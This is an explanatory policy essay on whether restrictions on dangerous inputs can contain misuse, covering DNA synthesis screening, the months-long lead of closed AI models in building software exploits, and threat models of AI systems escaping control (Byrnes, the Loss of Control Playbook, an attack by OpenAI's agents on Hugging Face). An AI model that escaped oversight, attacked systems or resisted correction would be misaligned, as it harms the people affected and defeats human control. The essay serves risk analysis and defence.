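Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2014) compared states that restricted sales at different times. They estimated that the restrictions cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories by 36%, but found no large change in use of the drug. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009) studied a 1995 operation against two companies that supplied producers in bulk. The price of methamphetamine tripled and its purity fell from about 90% to 20%, but the price returned to normal within four months.

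The restrictions still did some good, since home laboratories caused fires, burned children and left houses contaminated. But after the restrictions closed a route that many small producers used, larger producers outside American jurisdiction replaced the lost supply. A few large groups are easier to identify than thousands of home cooks, but they are also richer, better at adapting and harder to arrest.

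Production shifted on this scale because millions of customers kept paying for the drug, which gave producers a strong reason to find another route. A person who wants to commit mass murder has no comparable income from it, so restrictions on the materials needed may hold up better than the pseudoephedrine controls did. A state or a well-funded group could still look for a substitute.

Controls on pseudoephedrine did more to law-abiding people than make them sign a logbook. To keep their cold medicines on open shelves, many manufacturers replaced pseudoephedrine with phenylephrine. Millions of people bought the substitute for years before advisers to the Food and Drug Administration concluded unanimously in 2023 that phenylephrine taken by mouth does not relieve a blocked nose.

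### DNA made to order

A biologist who needs a piece of DNA can send its sequence to a company as a text file and receive the physical molecule by post. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), by the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), reports that making poliovirus from synthetic DNA cost $300,000 in 2002 and that equivalent material now costs less than $1,000. That is a fall of at least 300-fold in 24 years, or about 21% a year. The lower estimates for AI imply that the cost of training a model falls 4.5-fold a year, and at that rate the same drop would take less than four years.

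The trial with novices suggests that laboratory skill still limits what most people could do with such an order. But before shipping it, a supplier can check whether the sequence matches a known pathogen or toxin and whether the customer has a plausible reason to want it. IFP says its authors and their partners assessed more than 200 other points where a government could intervene, from pipettes to safety cabinets, and found none as promising as these checks.

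IFP counts only about 200 companies that make gene-length DNA, with a third in China, a quarter in the United States and 11% in the EU. Probably hundreds of thousands of scientists rely on synthetic DNA, so each company's checks cover many people.

### Voluntary screening

Five suppliers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed on a common screening procedure. According to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, the consortium now has 36 member companies with about 80% of the world market. Roughly one order in five goes unscreened, according to an inference in *Jaime M. Yassif, PhD*, a staff profile from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative.

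That figure describes an average order, but an attacker can choose where to buy. At most 36 of about 200 suppliers, or 18%, belong to the consortium, since some of its members make machines and do not sell DNA. Other suppliers may also screen, but market share overstates the protection against an attacker who looks for a careless company.

IFP reports that a 2025 study found many suppliers shipping potentially dangerous genetic sequences without adequate checks. Experts disputed the study's methods, but IFP says several unpublished studies reached the same general conclusion. IFP's writers helped run one of those studies and work for a fund that pays for screening projects, so this is not independent confirmation. They also say they had a short piece of a dangerous virus's genome delivered to their shared office without being asked any questions.

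Cheaper DNA makes voluntary screening harder to sustain, because the cost of checks becomes a larger part of the price. IFP cites a study in which human review cost $14.04 per customer and an AI-assisted check cost $1.18. A gene-length order typically costs $70 to $210, so checking the customer for every order would add 7% to 20% with human review and less than 2% with AI assistance. A company that skips the checks saves that money and ships sooner. Large suppliers have therefore asked for compulsory rules, which would also suit them because they can absorb the costs more easily than small rivals.

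### How much coverage is enough?

ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* warns that one poorly regulated supplier can defeat screening for everyone. IFP disagrees, arguing that screening also deters misuse and helps police find people who attempt it. It aims for 80% of suppliers to screen.

A simple calculation shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose a share c of suppliers screen, screening catches a dangerous order with probability e, and police stop the customer with probability r after each order it catches. An attacker who picks suppliers at random, and keeps trying until one ships the order or the police intervene, succeeds with probability

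(1 − ce) / (1 − ce + cer)

If screening catches 90% of dangerous orders and half of refused orders lead to police action, the attacker succeeds 91% of the time when 18% of suppliers screen, 44% when 80% do, and 18% when all do. But if refused orders never lead to police action, the attacker always succeeds eventually, even if all suppliers screen. An attacker who knows which suppliers don't screen also always succeeds, as long as there is at least one.

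IFP's more detailed model gives a similar pattern, with little benefit at low coverage and rapid gains above 50% to 60%. IFP compares screening with LoJack, a hidden radio tracker for cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities that introduced it, although fewer than 2% of cars had one, because thieves could not tell which cars did. IFP therefore opposes publishing lists of suppliers that screen. But a careful attacker may find out which suppliers screen anyway, for instance by placing harmless test orders.

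### From guidance to binding rules

The US government published voluntary guidance in 2010 and revised it in 2023. A stronger framework followed in April 2024. According to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from ASPR, the federal health preparedness agency, scientists with federal life sciences funding would have to buy synthetic DNA, and machines that make it, only from suppliers that followed the framework. Suppliers could simply declare that they followed it. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* found that practices remained highly uneven under this approach.

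In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework, which left its status uncertain for well over a year. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) reported that, as a result, the government had not issued its promised guidance on how suppliers should catch sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they do not resemble anything on an official list. Suppliers were due to start catching these sequences on 13 October 2026.

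The replacement came on 5 November, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out its terms. Federally funded scientists may buy only from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier has to:

- screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA) with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified
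- verify its customers
- report flagged orders
- keep records for at least eight years

NIST will also test suppliers by posing as an adversary. A scientist who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and remain ineligible for it for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against the whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

Private laboratories, companies and individuals who take no federal research money can still buy from any supplier. Some suppliers will screen every customer because it is simpler, but one that serves only private buyers has no duty to screen and little reason to pay for it. The policy may also weaken the uncertainty that IFP wants to preserve, since scientists must be able to find out which suppliers are certified. NIST's work depends on funding that Congress may not provide.

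A bill from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar would require gene synthesis screening by every supplier that sells to American customers, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. As of 12 November, Congress had passed neither this bill nor a House counterpart, according to NTI.

The EU and the UK are further behind on enforcement. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, report that the EU's proposed Biotech Act would bind every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA there, with fines of up to 5% of worldwide revenue. They don't expect it to be adopted until 2027. The UK's October 2024 guidance is voluntary. In late 2026 the American funding condition was therefore the strongest rule in force among the three jurisdictions, and none of them required screening of every order.

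American rules can still affect suppliers elsewhere. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that the United States makes 30% to 40% of worldwide purchases, and suggest that a rule for every supplier selling there could reduce the risk from about half of all orders. IFP spoke to a German supplier that had adopted better screening software because its customers wanted to qualify for American grants. American rules have the least influence over companies with few American customers. China has no national screening rules, although some of its largest suppliers belong to the consortium.

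### Benchtop machines

A benchtop synthesiser makes DNA inside the buyer's own laboratory, so no outside company sees the order. Few laboratories have one today, but IFP expects the machines to become more common and to make longer sequences. It also says that nobody in the world works full-time on securing these machines.

The 2024 framework covered sales of these machines to federally funded buyers. The new American policy also requires the machine itself to block any job that verified screening software has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. This puts the duty on a small number of manufacturers, which can build in the check before sale.

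Machines already in use are harder to deal with. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), which relays a *Science* article, reports a warning from Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University that the policy covers only new machines. It encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy machines back but does not require them to. Every year without a rule adds machines that a later rule will not reach. Gronvall also points out that scientists can alter organisms without ordering synthetic DNA, and IFP considers stocks of live pathogens comparably important to secure.

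### People affected and firms that must comply

The three sets of rules reach very different numbers of people and firms. Some of the figures are rough.

| Rule | People who may want to buy | Firms that apply it | What an ordinary buyer notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU limits on explosives precursors | About 450 million residents | Chemical makers, wholesalers, shops and online marketplaces, with no reliable total | Usually only that the product is weaker |
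| US limits on pseudoephedrine | About 300 million residents in 2006 | Roughly 60,000 pharmacies, plus other shops | Identification, a signature and a limit on quantity |
| DNA screening | Probably hundreds of thousands of scientists | About 200 makers of gene-length DNA, plus makers of benchtop machines | An identity check and sometimes a delay |

A rule can therefore cover nearly everyone while placing duties on far fewer firms, and it is easier to enforce when there are fewer of those firms. NIST could plausibly test 200 DNA suppliers, but no agency can regularly inspect every European shop that sells drain cleaner or fertiliser, so the Commission's complaints about poor awareness and enforcement are unsurprising. Extending DNA screening to makers of shorter pieces would also make enforcement harder, because IFP estimates that there are up to five times as many of them.

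These rules also differ in how much information they collect about ordinary people. Most Europeans who buy a weak cleaning product leave no record. Americans who buy some cold medicines have to give a name and signature, and a biologist's order may stay on file for eight years. Concentration limits intrude least because they change the product instead of monitoring the buyer, but they work only if a weaker version is still useful.

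All three approaches depend on someone having to supply a material or service. They are less effective when buyers can make the product themselves or find a substitute, or when they already own the equipment. Examples include a printed gun, an old benchtop synthesiser and an AI model that runs on the user's own gaming card.

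## Does the leading developers' head start give defenders enough time?

In 2026 a downloadable model roughly matched a restricted one at building software exploits after about 20 weeks. That was long enough for defenders to find thousands of flaws, but not for everyone to install the fixes. AI developers' head starts are much shorter than the well over a decade the US government has had to set rules for DNA screening.

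### Who gets an ability first

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) jointly models two effects of cheaper training. More developers can afford a given level of performance (the access effect), and each developer can train a better model on the same budget (the performance effect).

Suppose three developers keep their budgets fixed while the cost of a given ability falls 4.5-fold a year. Suppose also that a model's score rises by one point each time its developer's budget buys ten times as much, and that some dangerous ability requires a score of 10.

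| Year | Score with $1 billion | Score with $10 million | Score with $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| 3.1 | 12 | 10 | 8 |
| 6.1 | 14 | 12 | 10 |

The second developer gets the dangerous ability after three years and the third after six, but the biggest spender stays two points ahead throughout. Its head start in years is

log(R) / log(g)

where R is the ratio between the two budgets and g is the yearly fall in cost. With R at 100 and g at 4.5, this gives 3.1 years. If g were 15, it would be 1.7 years, although the lead in points would be the same. Faster progress therefore gives defenders less time even when it helps every developer equally. A leader that doubled its budget before reaching the ability would gain less than six months at the slower rate.

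The lead can shrink if there is a ceiling on useful performance. Pilz and colleagues cite programs that read handwritten digits, which passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s and had little left to gain. In the numerical example, if scores above 12 had no practical use, the second developer would catch up in year 6. Even then, the leader could run more copies of its model for defence.

Copying can remove most of the head start, because someone who downloads or steals the weights doesn't have to pay for training. For some abilities, the large developers may have no head start. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the computing used for GPT-3. A small laboratory could be the first to build a specialised biological model of that size. Developers may also overlook a dangerous ability in their own model until it is widely available.

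### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls this period an adaptation buffer. It begins when people can clearly see that an ability is coming and ends when the ability is widely available. She opposes trying to block access indefinitely but suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay releasing open equivalents, or researchers can forecast and test for dangerous abilities sooner so that the buffer starts earlier.

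What people do with the time matters as much as how much of it they have. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, describe a chain of events that runs from developing an ability, through its spread and use, to an initial harm and then the wider damage. Rules for developers act on the first two links. Adaptation acts on the other three, and for an attack on a power grid it could mean:

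- avoiding the attack, by detecting intruders early and making arrest more likely
- defending against it, by repairing the flaws it would use
- remedying the damage, with backup power for hospitals and practised plans for restarting the grid

A backup generator works whichever flaw the attackers used, so its owner doesn't have to predict the attack, but someone still has to buy and install it in time. Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle in which society identifies a risk, chooses a response, then carries it out and measures the result. They warn that carrying out a response can be slow even after the risk is identified and the response chosen. For example, governments took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were well known.

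### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from commercial release, as Chmura (2026) describes in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*. The company instead gave the model to trusted defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. They used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic analysis by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026). Some of those vulnerabilities may still have been unfixed when attackers got similar models.

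In June Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, but soon had to suspend it temporarily. Anthropic hosted the model and filtered hacking requests, so the release helped attackers much less than making the model downloadable would have.

CAISI rated the hacking ability of GLM-5.2, a downloadable model released on 16 June, as similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, from February, and the UK's AI Security Institute reached a similar view. Some people thought GLM-5.2 had already caught up with Mythos. SecureWorld's *Alert* announced that it had matched Mythos at finding bugs, but finding a bug is easier than building a working attack from it.

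GLM-5.3 is a better candidate. If Z.ai kept to its announced two-week delay, it released the weights around 28 August, 143 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In Anthropic's tests, the two models built complete exploits at nearly the same rate. Fasano and colleagues wrote that models similar to Mythos "have now arrived". The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports a US government estimate that GLM-5.3 trailed the leading American systems by about four months, which fits a late-August release.

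The match may have come later on a broader measure. The cybersecurity index that put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind would place it level with closed models from early 2026, before Mythos Preview. So 143 days is a fair estimate of the head start in building exploits, but probably an underestimate for hacking as a whole.

Falling costs alone can't easily explain how Z.ai caught up so quickly. If costs fall 4.5-fold a year and nothing else helped, a gap of 143 days implies that Anthropic's budget was only 1.8 times Z.ai's. If they fall 15-fold a year, it implies about 2.9 times. Anthropic probably spends far more than three times as much on computing as Z.ai. Copying, or a deliberate focus on hacking, probably helped Z.ai catch up. Axios reports that Z.ai trained the model specifically for this kind of work.

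### How long a fix takes

Defenders have to find a flaw, write a patch (a correction to the software) and get people to install it. Researchers who report a flaw usually give the software's maker up to 90 days before they publish the details. Verizon's 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations then took about 55 days to fix half of the flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting, and had not fixed 8% after a year.

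Suppose Mythos found a flaw on the day of its announcement and the software's maker used the full 90 days. At Verizon's rate, half of the affected systems would have the patch after 145 days, two days after GLM-5.3's weights were due. Many companies write patches in less than 90 days. But defenders found most of the flaws after the first day, and organisations probably take longer to install a patch when nobody is known to be exploiting the flaw.

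A published patch also shows attackers where the flaw was. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested how quickly GLM-5.3 could use this information to attack Firefox. Mozilla, which makes the browser, publishes fixes to its code before they reach users. The model had up to 48 hours to attack each Firefox version, using only what was public when that version came out.

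GLM-5.3 successfully attacked all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. It built a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer without the visitor clicking on anything. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. Firefox now ships updates weekly, so an attacker who started on release day would have had at least five days to use the exploit before the next version.

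The attack was harder than the $1,000 suggests. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including a realistic test environment. Their attacks on the most recent versions also relied on a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October after they reported it. They spent about as much on Google's Chrome and failed. But Kumari reports that Anthropic got the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash to build an exploit from a recently disclosed Chrome flaw and another known one. That took 20 minutes of a person's attention, eight hours of the model's work and $20.40, so Chrome users who delay updates are probably at risk too.

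Keeping source code secret is only a partial defense. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* reports that Mythos Preview built eight complete attacks from 21 patches for the core of Windows, whose source code is private. Nobody has published a comparable test of an open-weight model.

A head start of several months helps defenders find flaws and write patches, but once a patch is public they may have only a day or two to install it. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, and shipping them sooner.

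### Black October

Five serious security problems became public between 16 and 23 October 2026, in an episode people began calling Black October, according to Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on*. They were flaws in the programming language PHP, a Google compression library, the Plex media server and the software development service GitLab, and the compromise of eight keys belonging to eMudhra, a company that issues the certificates that prove a website's identity.

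The PHP flaws, known as PHP2Shell, could let an attacker take over a web server. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* says that PHP runs on about 70% of websites whose server language is known. PHP's maintainers planned to release details and patches together on 21 October, but a forum user revealed the flaws' existence a day early. Amazon had already recorded an attempt to exploit them on a decoy server on 17 October. According to CNews' *Positive Technologies представила ноябрьский дайджест трендовых уязвимостей* (2026), the internet company Cloudflare counted tens of thousands of attempts within 45 minutes of disclosure and hundreds of thousands within two hours.

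Few of those attempts are known to have worked. Hacktron says that an attacker has to adapt the exploit to each server, and that the security company Wiz had not seen a complete attack succeed in its own data. But one campaign took over 24 firewalls in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, including two that belonged to an organisation affiliated with the US government.

Hacktron also tested how well AI models could adapt the exploit. Frontier models adapted it in hours, but the open models Hacktron tried failed. The leading developers still had a head start on this task in October, and criminals who relied on downloaded models could not yet use the flaws widely.

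It is unclear how much AI contributed to the wave. Investigators found signs of AI-assisted tools on the firewall attackers' machines but no direct evidence that AI had written the exploit. A surge in disclosures may also mean that defenders are finding more old flaws, which was the purpose of Project Glasswing.

### Lambert's second thoughts

Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, had argued a few weeks earlier that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos's weights in April. He expected more security incidents but no sudden change in the level of risk. He pointed to GLM-5.3, which he thought had crossed the same threshold. More than a month after its release, there was little public sign of harm.

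In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, published on 30 October after the wave of disclosures, Lambert (2026) largely stood by this but admitted he was nervous. He was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the whole industry maintains software. He also gave more credit to safety researchers who had predicted a period of instability. He still thought some people had exaggerated, including the podcaster Rob Wiblin, who had said Mythos would be "an actual disaster" in criminals' hands. Lambert pointed out that an attacker who finds a browser flaw still has to get victims to visit a malicious page, and that the chaos had so far been confined to companies running large digital products.

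The lack of a catastrophe is evidence against the most alarming predictions, though it covers only a few weeks. It is weaker evidence for Lambert's claim about April, because defenders had already been using Mythos for more than four months when GLM-5.3 arrived. If Mythos had leaked in April, attackers would have had the same ability while thousands of flaws were still unknown to the people who could fix them. September could just as well have been quiet because the head start worked.

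### Warning does not help equally in every field

In hacking, a defender with a strong model can search for the same flaws as an attacker and fix them for everyone who installs the patch. Biology has no equivalent of a patch that users can install overnight. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a biological agent designed with a weaker model. Defenders who know that models can help design pathogens also still don't know which pathogen to prepare for.

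The fastest Covid-19 vaccines took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence to approval, and distributing them took much longer. Rules can take even longer. The replacement for the 2024 US framework for DNA screening will take full effect three and a half years after the original framework, about nine times the 143 days in the Mythos case.

Warning can still help in biology despite these figures. Toner suggests stockpiling protective equipment, expanding disease monitoring, and developing antivirals and vaccines that work against many pathogens. Good masks protect against most airborne diseases, including ones nobody has seen yet, so governments can buy them before anyone knows what the attack will be. But they would have to start preparing years before the ability spreads. Toner thought the buffer for models that help novices create known pathogens had already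 begun when she wrote, and she called for preparations to start then.

She is less confident that the approach would work against AI systems that escape control, because people have no experience of adapting to machines more capable than themselves. Pilz and colleagues add that a leading developer can't safely use a model for defense if it can't control the model. A leader that slowed down to solve this problem would also lose some of its head start.

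### Defenders who cannot keep up

The same head start protects some defenders much more than others. GitLab's *PHP2Shell* (2026) lists which systems had a fix on 22 October, the day after PHP released it. Ubuntu and Debian, two widely used versions of the Linux operating system, had patched packages ready. Red Hat had not yet patched its PHP 8.4 package for one of its current systems, and it will never patch some of its older packages. Developers who built their software on someone else's prepackaged copy of PHP had to wait for its maintainer to update it.

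Others have a patch and don't install it. Plex fixed its flaws in early August, but more than ten weeks later attackers were still using them to mine cryptocurrency at victims' expense. SecureWorld quotes a security specialist who expects cheap attack tools to do the most damage to industrial equipment, cameras and building controls, whose owners often don't know what they have connected and seldom update it. Doubling the head start might make little difference to these owners.

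The head start may also be getting shorter, since AISI found that open models lag by less in hacking than they did in 2025. A three-month lag would cover about one customary disclosure period, leaving no time to install the patch. Toner warns that a new technique could also suddenly make already downloaded models much better at hacking, giving defenders no warning.

Measuring the head start from Mythos may overstate how much warning defenders had. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that criminals gain more from an agent they can run privately through every stage of an attack than from one exceptional skill. The Vapor Panda campaign in October supports his argument, because it ran mostly on a DeepSeek model. For ordinary espionage and extortion, the head start had probably ended before anyone released a downloadable model as capable as Mythos.

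### Cheap models for defenders

Defenders can download the same models. When Z.ai released GLM-5.3, it argued that open-source programmers and small security teams should have access to cyber-defence tools, Baptista and Chen report. Hugging Face had already used GLM-5.2 to respond to the attack by OpenAI's agents. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems able to stop one attack can fend off millions more, but a critic, Papadatos, calls this overstated, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

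The cost of the Firefox attacks partly supports Delangue. At $1,000 per version, Mozilla could run the same attack on its own software before every weekly release for about $52,000 a year, plus the cost of setting it up. Firefox has about 200 million users, so that is a fraction of a cent each. An attacker would pay a similar amount per version for an exploit that might stop working within a week.

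This advantage depends on someone being able to act on the flaws the model finds. Mozilla can write a patch and send it to nearly all its users automatically. Volunteers who maintain a small open-source project may get more reports than they can read, and the owner of an old factory controller may have no supplier left to write a patch. A cheap model helps them find more flaws, but they lack the people to repair the software or the money to replace the equipment.

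## Can rules aimed at a few actors be enough, or must they reach nearly everyone?

Rules for a few actors are enough if everyone they leave out would cause catastrophes no more often than the world is willing to tolerate. A short formula shows what this depends on:

expected catastrophes a year = N × p × s × (1 − c)

N is the number of actors able to obtain a dangerous system, p is the chance that each of them attempts an attack in a given year, and s is the chance that an attempt succeeds. Coverage, c, is the share of attempts that the rules stop. For accidents, p is the yearly chance that an actor loses control of a system, and s is the chance that this ends in catastrophe. If people will tolerate λ catastrophes a year, coverage has to be at least

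1 − λ / (N × p × s)

Suppose p is 0.001, s is 0.1 and the tolerable rate λ is 0.001, or one catastrophe in a thousand years. Ten actors would cause an average of 0.001 catastrophes a year, which meets that limit without a regime. Ten thousand would cause one a year, so a regime would have to cover 99.9% of them. A million would cause 100 a year, so it would have to cover 99.999%. Each tenfold increase in N cuts the share of actors that can be left uncovered by a factor of ten.

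These values are invented, and the answer changes a great deal with p:

| Able actors (N) | Coverage needed if p is 0.001 | If p is 1 in a million | If p is 1 in 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | None | None | None |
| 10,000 | 99.9% | None | None |
| 1 million | 99.999% | 99% | 90% |
| 10 million | 99.9999% | 99.9% | 99% |

A p of 0.001 looks much too high for deliberate attacks, because a million actors would then make 1,000 attempts at mass murder every year. That value is less implausible for people who run capable agents carelessly.

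Coverage is the share of attempts, not actors, that a rule reaches. A rule that binds 99% of the population covers very little if the dangerous people are in the other 1%. Binding just ten developers can cover nearly everything if everyone else gets their models from them. Strictly speaking, a rule on those developers lowers N, the number of able actors, because it stops other people from becoming able.

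By the same formula, rules that work perfectly on the listed actors and have no effect on the rest are enough as long as the number of unlisted actors who are capable stays below λ / (p × s). That limit is ten in the first example, and 10,000 if p is one in a million.

### Unequal actors and shared failures

The formula wrongly gives every actor the same p, which can greatly overstate the coverage needed. Suppose the first ten actors each have a p of 0.001 and a million newcomers each have a p of one in 10 million. Together they would cause an average of 0.11 catastrophes a year. Coverage would have to be about 91%, rather than the 99.999% needed if the newcomers were as dangerous as the first ten, because average p fell almost as fast as N rose. The newcomers would still account for ten-elevenths of the risk.

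The value of p can also rise. Bostrom notes that once somebody has carried out a new kind of attack, everyone knows it is possible, and more people will consider it. On that view, p could jump after the first success, when the authorities are busiest.

Attempts also depend on one another. This doesn't change the expected number of catastrophes, but it changes when they happen. An average of one a year could mean a hundred clustered in a single year of each century. If one catastrophe would end civilisation, clustering is better, because more years pass without any.

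It is worse when the rules fail against every actor at once. Suppose a regime stops 99.9% of attempts in 99 years out of 100, but in the remaining year somebody publishes a way around it and it stops none. A regime that relies on one checkpoint can look excellent until that year. Averaged over the 100 years, though, coverage is 98.9%, so the regime misses eleven times as many attempts as it would have without the bad year.

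Better defences lower s, which reduces expected catastrophes as much as the same percentage cut in N. In the first example, with a million actors, cutting s from 0.1 to 0.001 leaves one expected catastrophe a year, the same as cutting the number of actors to 10,000. A government that cannot stop a model from spreading may still be able to make attacks fail.

### Watching the largest developers

Heim and Pilz argue for strong oversight of the biggest spenders on computing because new dangers will usually appear in their models first. Governments could require these companies to test for dangerous abilities, report what they find and protect their model weights from theft. While only a handful of companies can build these models, inspectors can visit all of them.

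They claim only that this works "at least for a time". They also want the leading companies to warn governments early and help build defences, because falling costs eventually let others build the same thing. They make an exception for abilities that are inherently hard to defend against and for models that nobody can control, where they want governments to prepare ways to delay the spread, including tighter control of access to computing.

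The argument covers both misuse and loss of control, and for loss of control, even a small number of actors can require high coverage. If each of ten developers had a 1% chance a year of losing control of a system, and one loss in ten became a catastrophe, the world would need 90% coverage with only ten actors. Rules aimed at a few actors are therefore worth having even if they later prove insufficient.

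The objection is that "a time" has become short, because downloadable models are only months behind the best closed ones. If 300,000 people rented machines to run a published model and s were 0.1, p could be no higher than about one in 30 million to stay within one catastrophe per thousand years. The obvious fix is to add every developer that could publish such a model to the list. The list would still be short, but it would include several Chinese developers, so one country's law could not bind them all.

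### Keeping dangerous AI from rogue actors

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose different tools for different actors. They expect rival powers to deter each other by threatening to sabotage any AI project that looks like a bid for dominance, which lowers p among a few states. Terrorists and small pariah states are harder to deter, so the plan is to lower N by denying them the technology.

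The plan has three parts:

- Chips. Sellers of advanced chips would need licences that record who has each one, and inspectors would check that the chips are still there. Chips could also estimate their own location from signal delays and shut down in the wrong country.
- Weights. Companies would protect them against terrorists and disloyal staff, and countries would agree never to publish models as capable as expert virologists.
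- Access. Companies that host models would filter dangerous requests and check customers' identities, with looser limits for verified scientists.

Hendrycks and colleagues do not propose securing model weights against the most capable spy agencies, because that could take years and would drive away the foreign researchers American companies depend on. In their view, a superpower that steals a model may pose far less danger than a company that publishes one, which makes it available to terrorists. Theft may add one capable actor to the number a defense must cover, while publication may add millions.

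One argument for chip controls is that the computing used to train a model has a correlation of over 95% with its scores on standard tests. This is good evidence that more computing makes a better model, but poor evidence that a limit on computing will keep a particular ability out of reach, because the computing needed for that ability shrinks every year. Chip controls also do little to stop people from downloading a finished model and running it on a gaming graphics card.

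This objection applies only partly to the proposed ban on publishing models that match expert virologists, because the ban is based on a model's ability, not on the amount of computing used. It would need China's agreement and tests that reliably show which models have crossed the line. Some developers already have policies similar to this, though nobody can enforce them.

Hendrycks and colleagues would use nonproliferation against terrorism and escaped AI agents, and deterrence against the danger that a state loses control of AI systems as they improve themselves. They call nonproliferation "not a permanent solution" to malicious use, and say it allows time to strengthen infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment. So they too expect N to grow eventually, and they need s to fall first.

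### Bostrom's preventive policing

Bostrom considers four ways to protect a world in which small groups can cause mass destruction. Humanity could stop developing technology, get rid of the variety of human motives, police everyone extremely effectively, or build strong global governance. He puts little hope in the first two. Stopping technological development would require people almost everywhere to stop inventing, and he thinks permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe.

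That leaves policing and governance. He concludes that general protection against any such technology would require "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance", in some cases before the technology exists. As a thought experiment, not a recommendation, he describes a "freedom tag" that everyone would wear so that monitors could see what they were doing.

He also acknowledges that narrower measures give partial protection against particular technologies. In biology, these include background checks on laboratory staff and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA, so that nobody needs a machine to make it themselves. Governments have since taken some steps towards the second measure by imposing duties on suppliers.

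Bostrom's conclusion follows if p never falls to zero in a large population and s stays high. He assumes both conditions in his story of nuclear bombs made from glass and batteries. Whether s will stay high for AI is an open question. Under his definition, a vulnerability can close again if people find an affordable way to prevent the damage.

Mass surveillance also flags many innocent people when plotters are rare. Suppose ten million people hold a dangerous model, ten of them plan to use it in an attack, and a monitoring system catches 99% of plotters but wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand. It would flag about 10,000 innocent people along with about ten plotters, and investigators would have to sort through all of them in time to stop each attack. Intrusive policing could also anger some people and raise p.

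*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests reducing the loss of privacy by having AI systems do the monitoring and then wiping their memories, so that no official would see most of what the systems observed. This would protect privacy only as long as nobody changed the systems' instructions. A government that already had a monitoring device on every person could use those devices against political opponents by updating their software.

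Hanson (2018), an economist replying to Bostrom in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is moving the world towards easy mass destruction and warns against relying too heavily on governance. The warning is the stronger point here, because if the remedy can itself cause a catastrophe, such as a permanent tyranny, that risk must be added to the total. A surveillance system with a 1% chance per century of causing such a catastrophe would use up a tenth of the tolerated rate in the example above.

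### Byrnes on AI that escapes control

Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, argues that well-behaved AI systems would in many cases fail to protect people from badly behaved ones, contrary to a common hope. An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that can do roughly any mental work a person can.

He gives four reasons why a good AGI might fail to stop a bad one. Destroying something may be easier than protecting it. People may not trust the good AGI enough to let it act without permission, while an escaped AGI wouldn't have to wait for any. Defenders may lack the resources they need. And some dangers may be impossible to stop once the bad AGI exists, so somebody would have to prevent its creation.

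Byrnes doubts that better computer security, global coordination or social resilience would solve these problems. The remedies he thinks might work are all extreme: forcibly preventing anyone from creating AGI, building a massive defence system, or relying on friendly AGIs that are not "corrigible", meaning that people could not correct them or switch them off. The last would depend entirely on getting the friendly AGIs' goals right the first time.

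If one escaped system is enough and s is close to 1, even a small N requires almost complete coverage. If each of a hundred developers had a 0.1% yearly chance of an escape, and every escape were fatal, coverage would have to be 99% to meet the example's standard. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) treats misalignment and plain malfunction as the triggers, neither of which requires a malicious owner. It adds that a safe system has to stay safe for its whole service life. A 1% yearly chance of failure adds up to 18% over 20 years.

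The value of s may be lower at first. An AI that expects its developer to replace it within months may act as soon as it has any chance of success, according to *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*. It might also overestimate its abilities, or want something much smaller than control of the world. Early escapes would then be more frequent but easier to defeat, and each failure would warn people about the next attempt. The attack on Hugging Face is consistent with this, though OpenAI's agents were not trying to take over anything. Byrnes's argument is about more capable systems, for which there is no record.

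### MIRI's draft treaty

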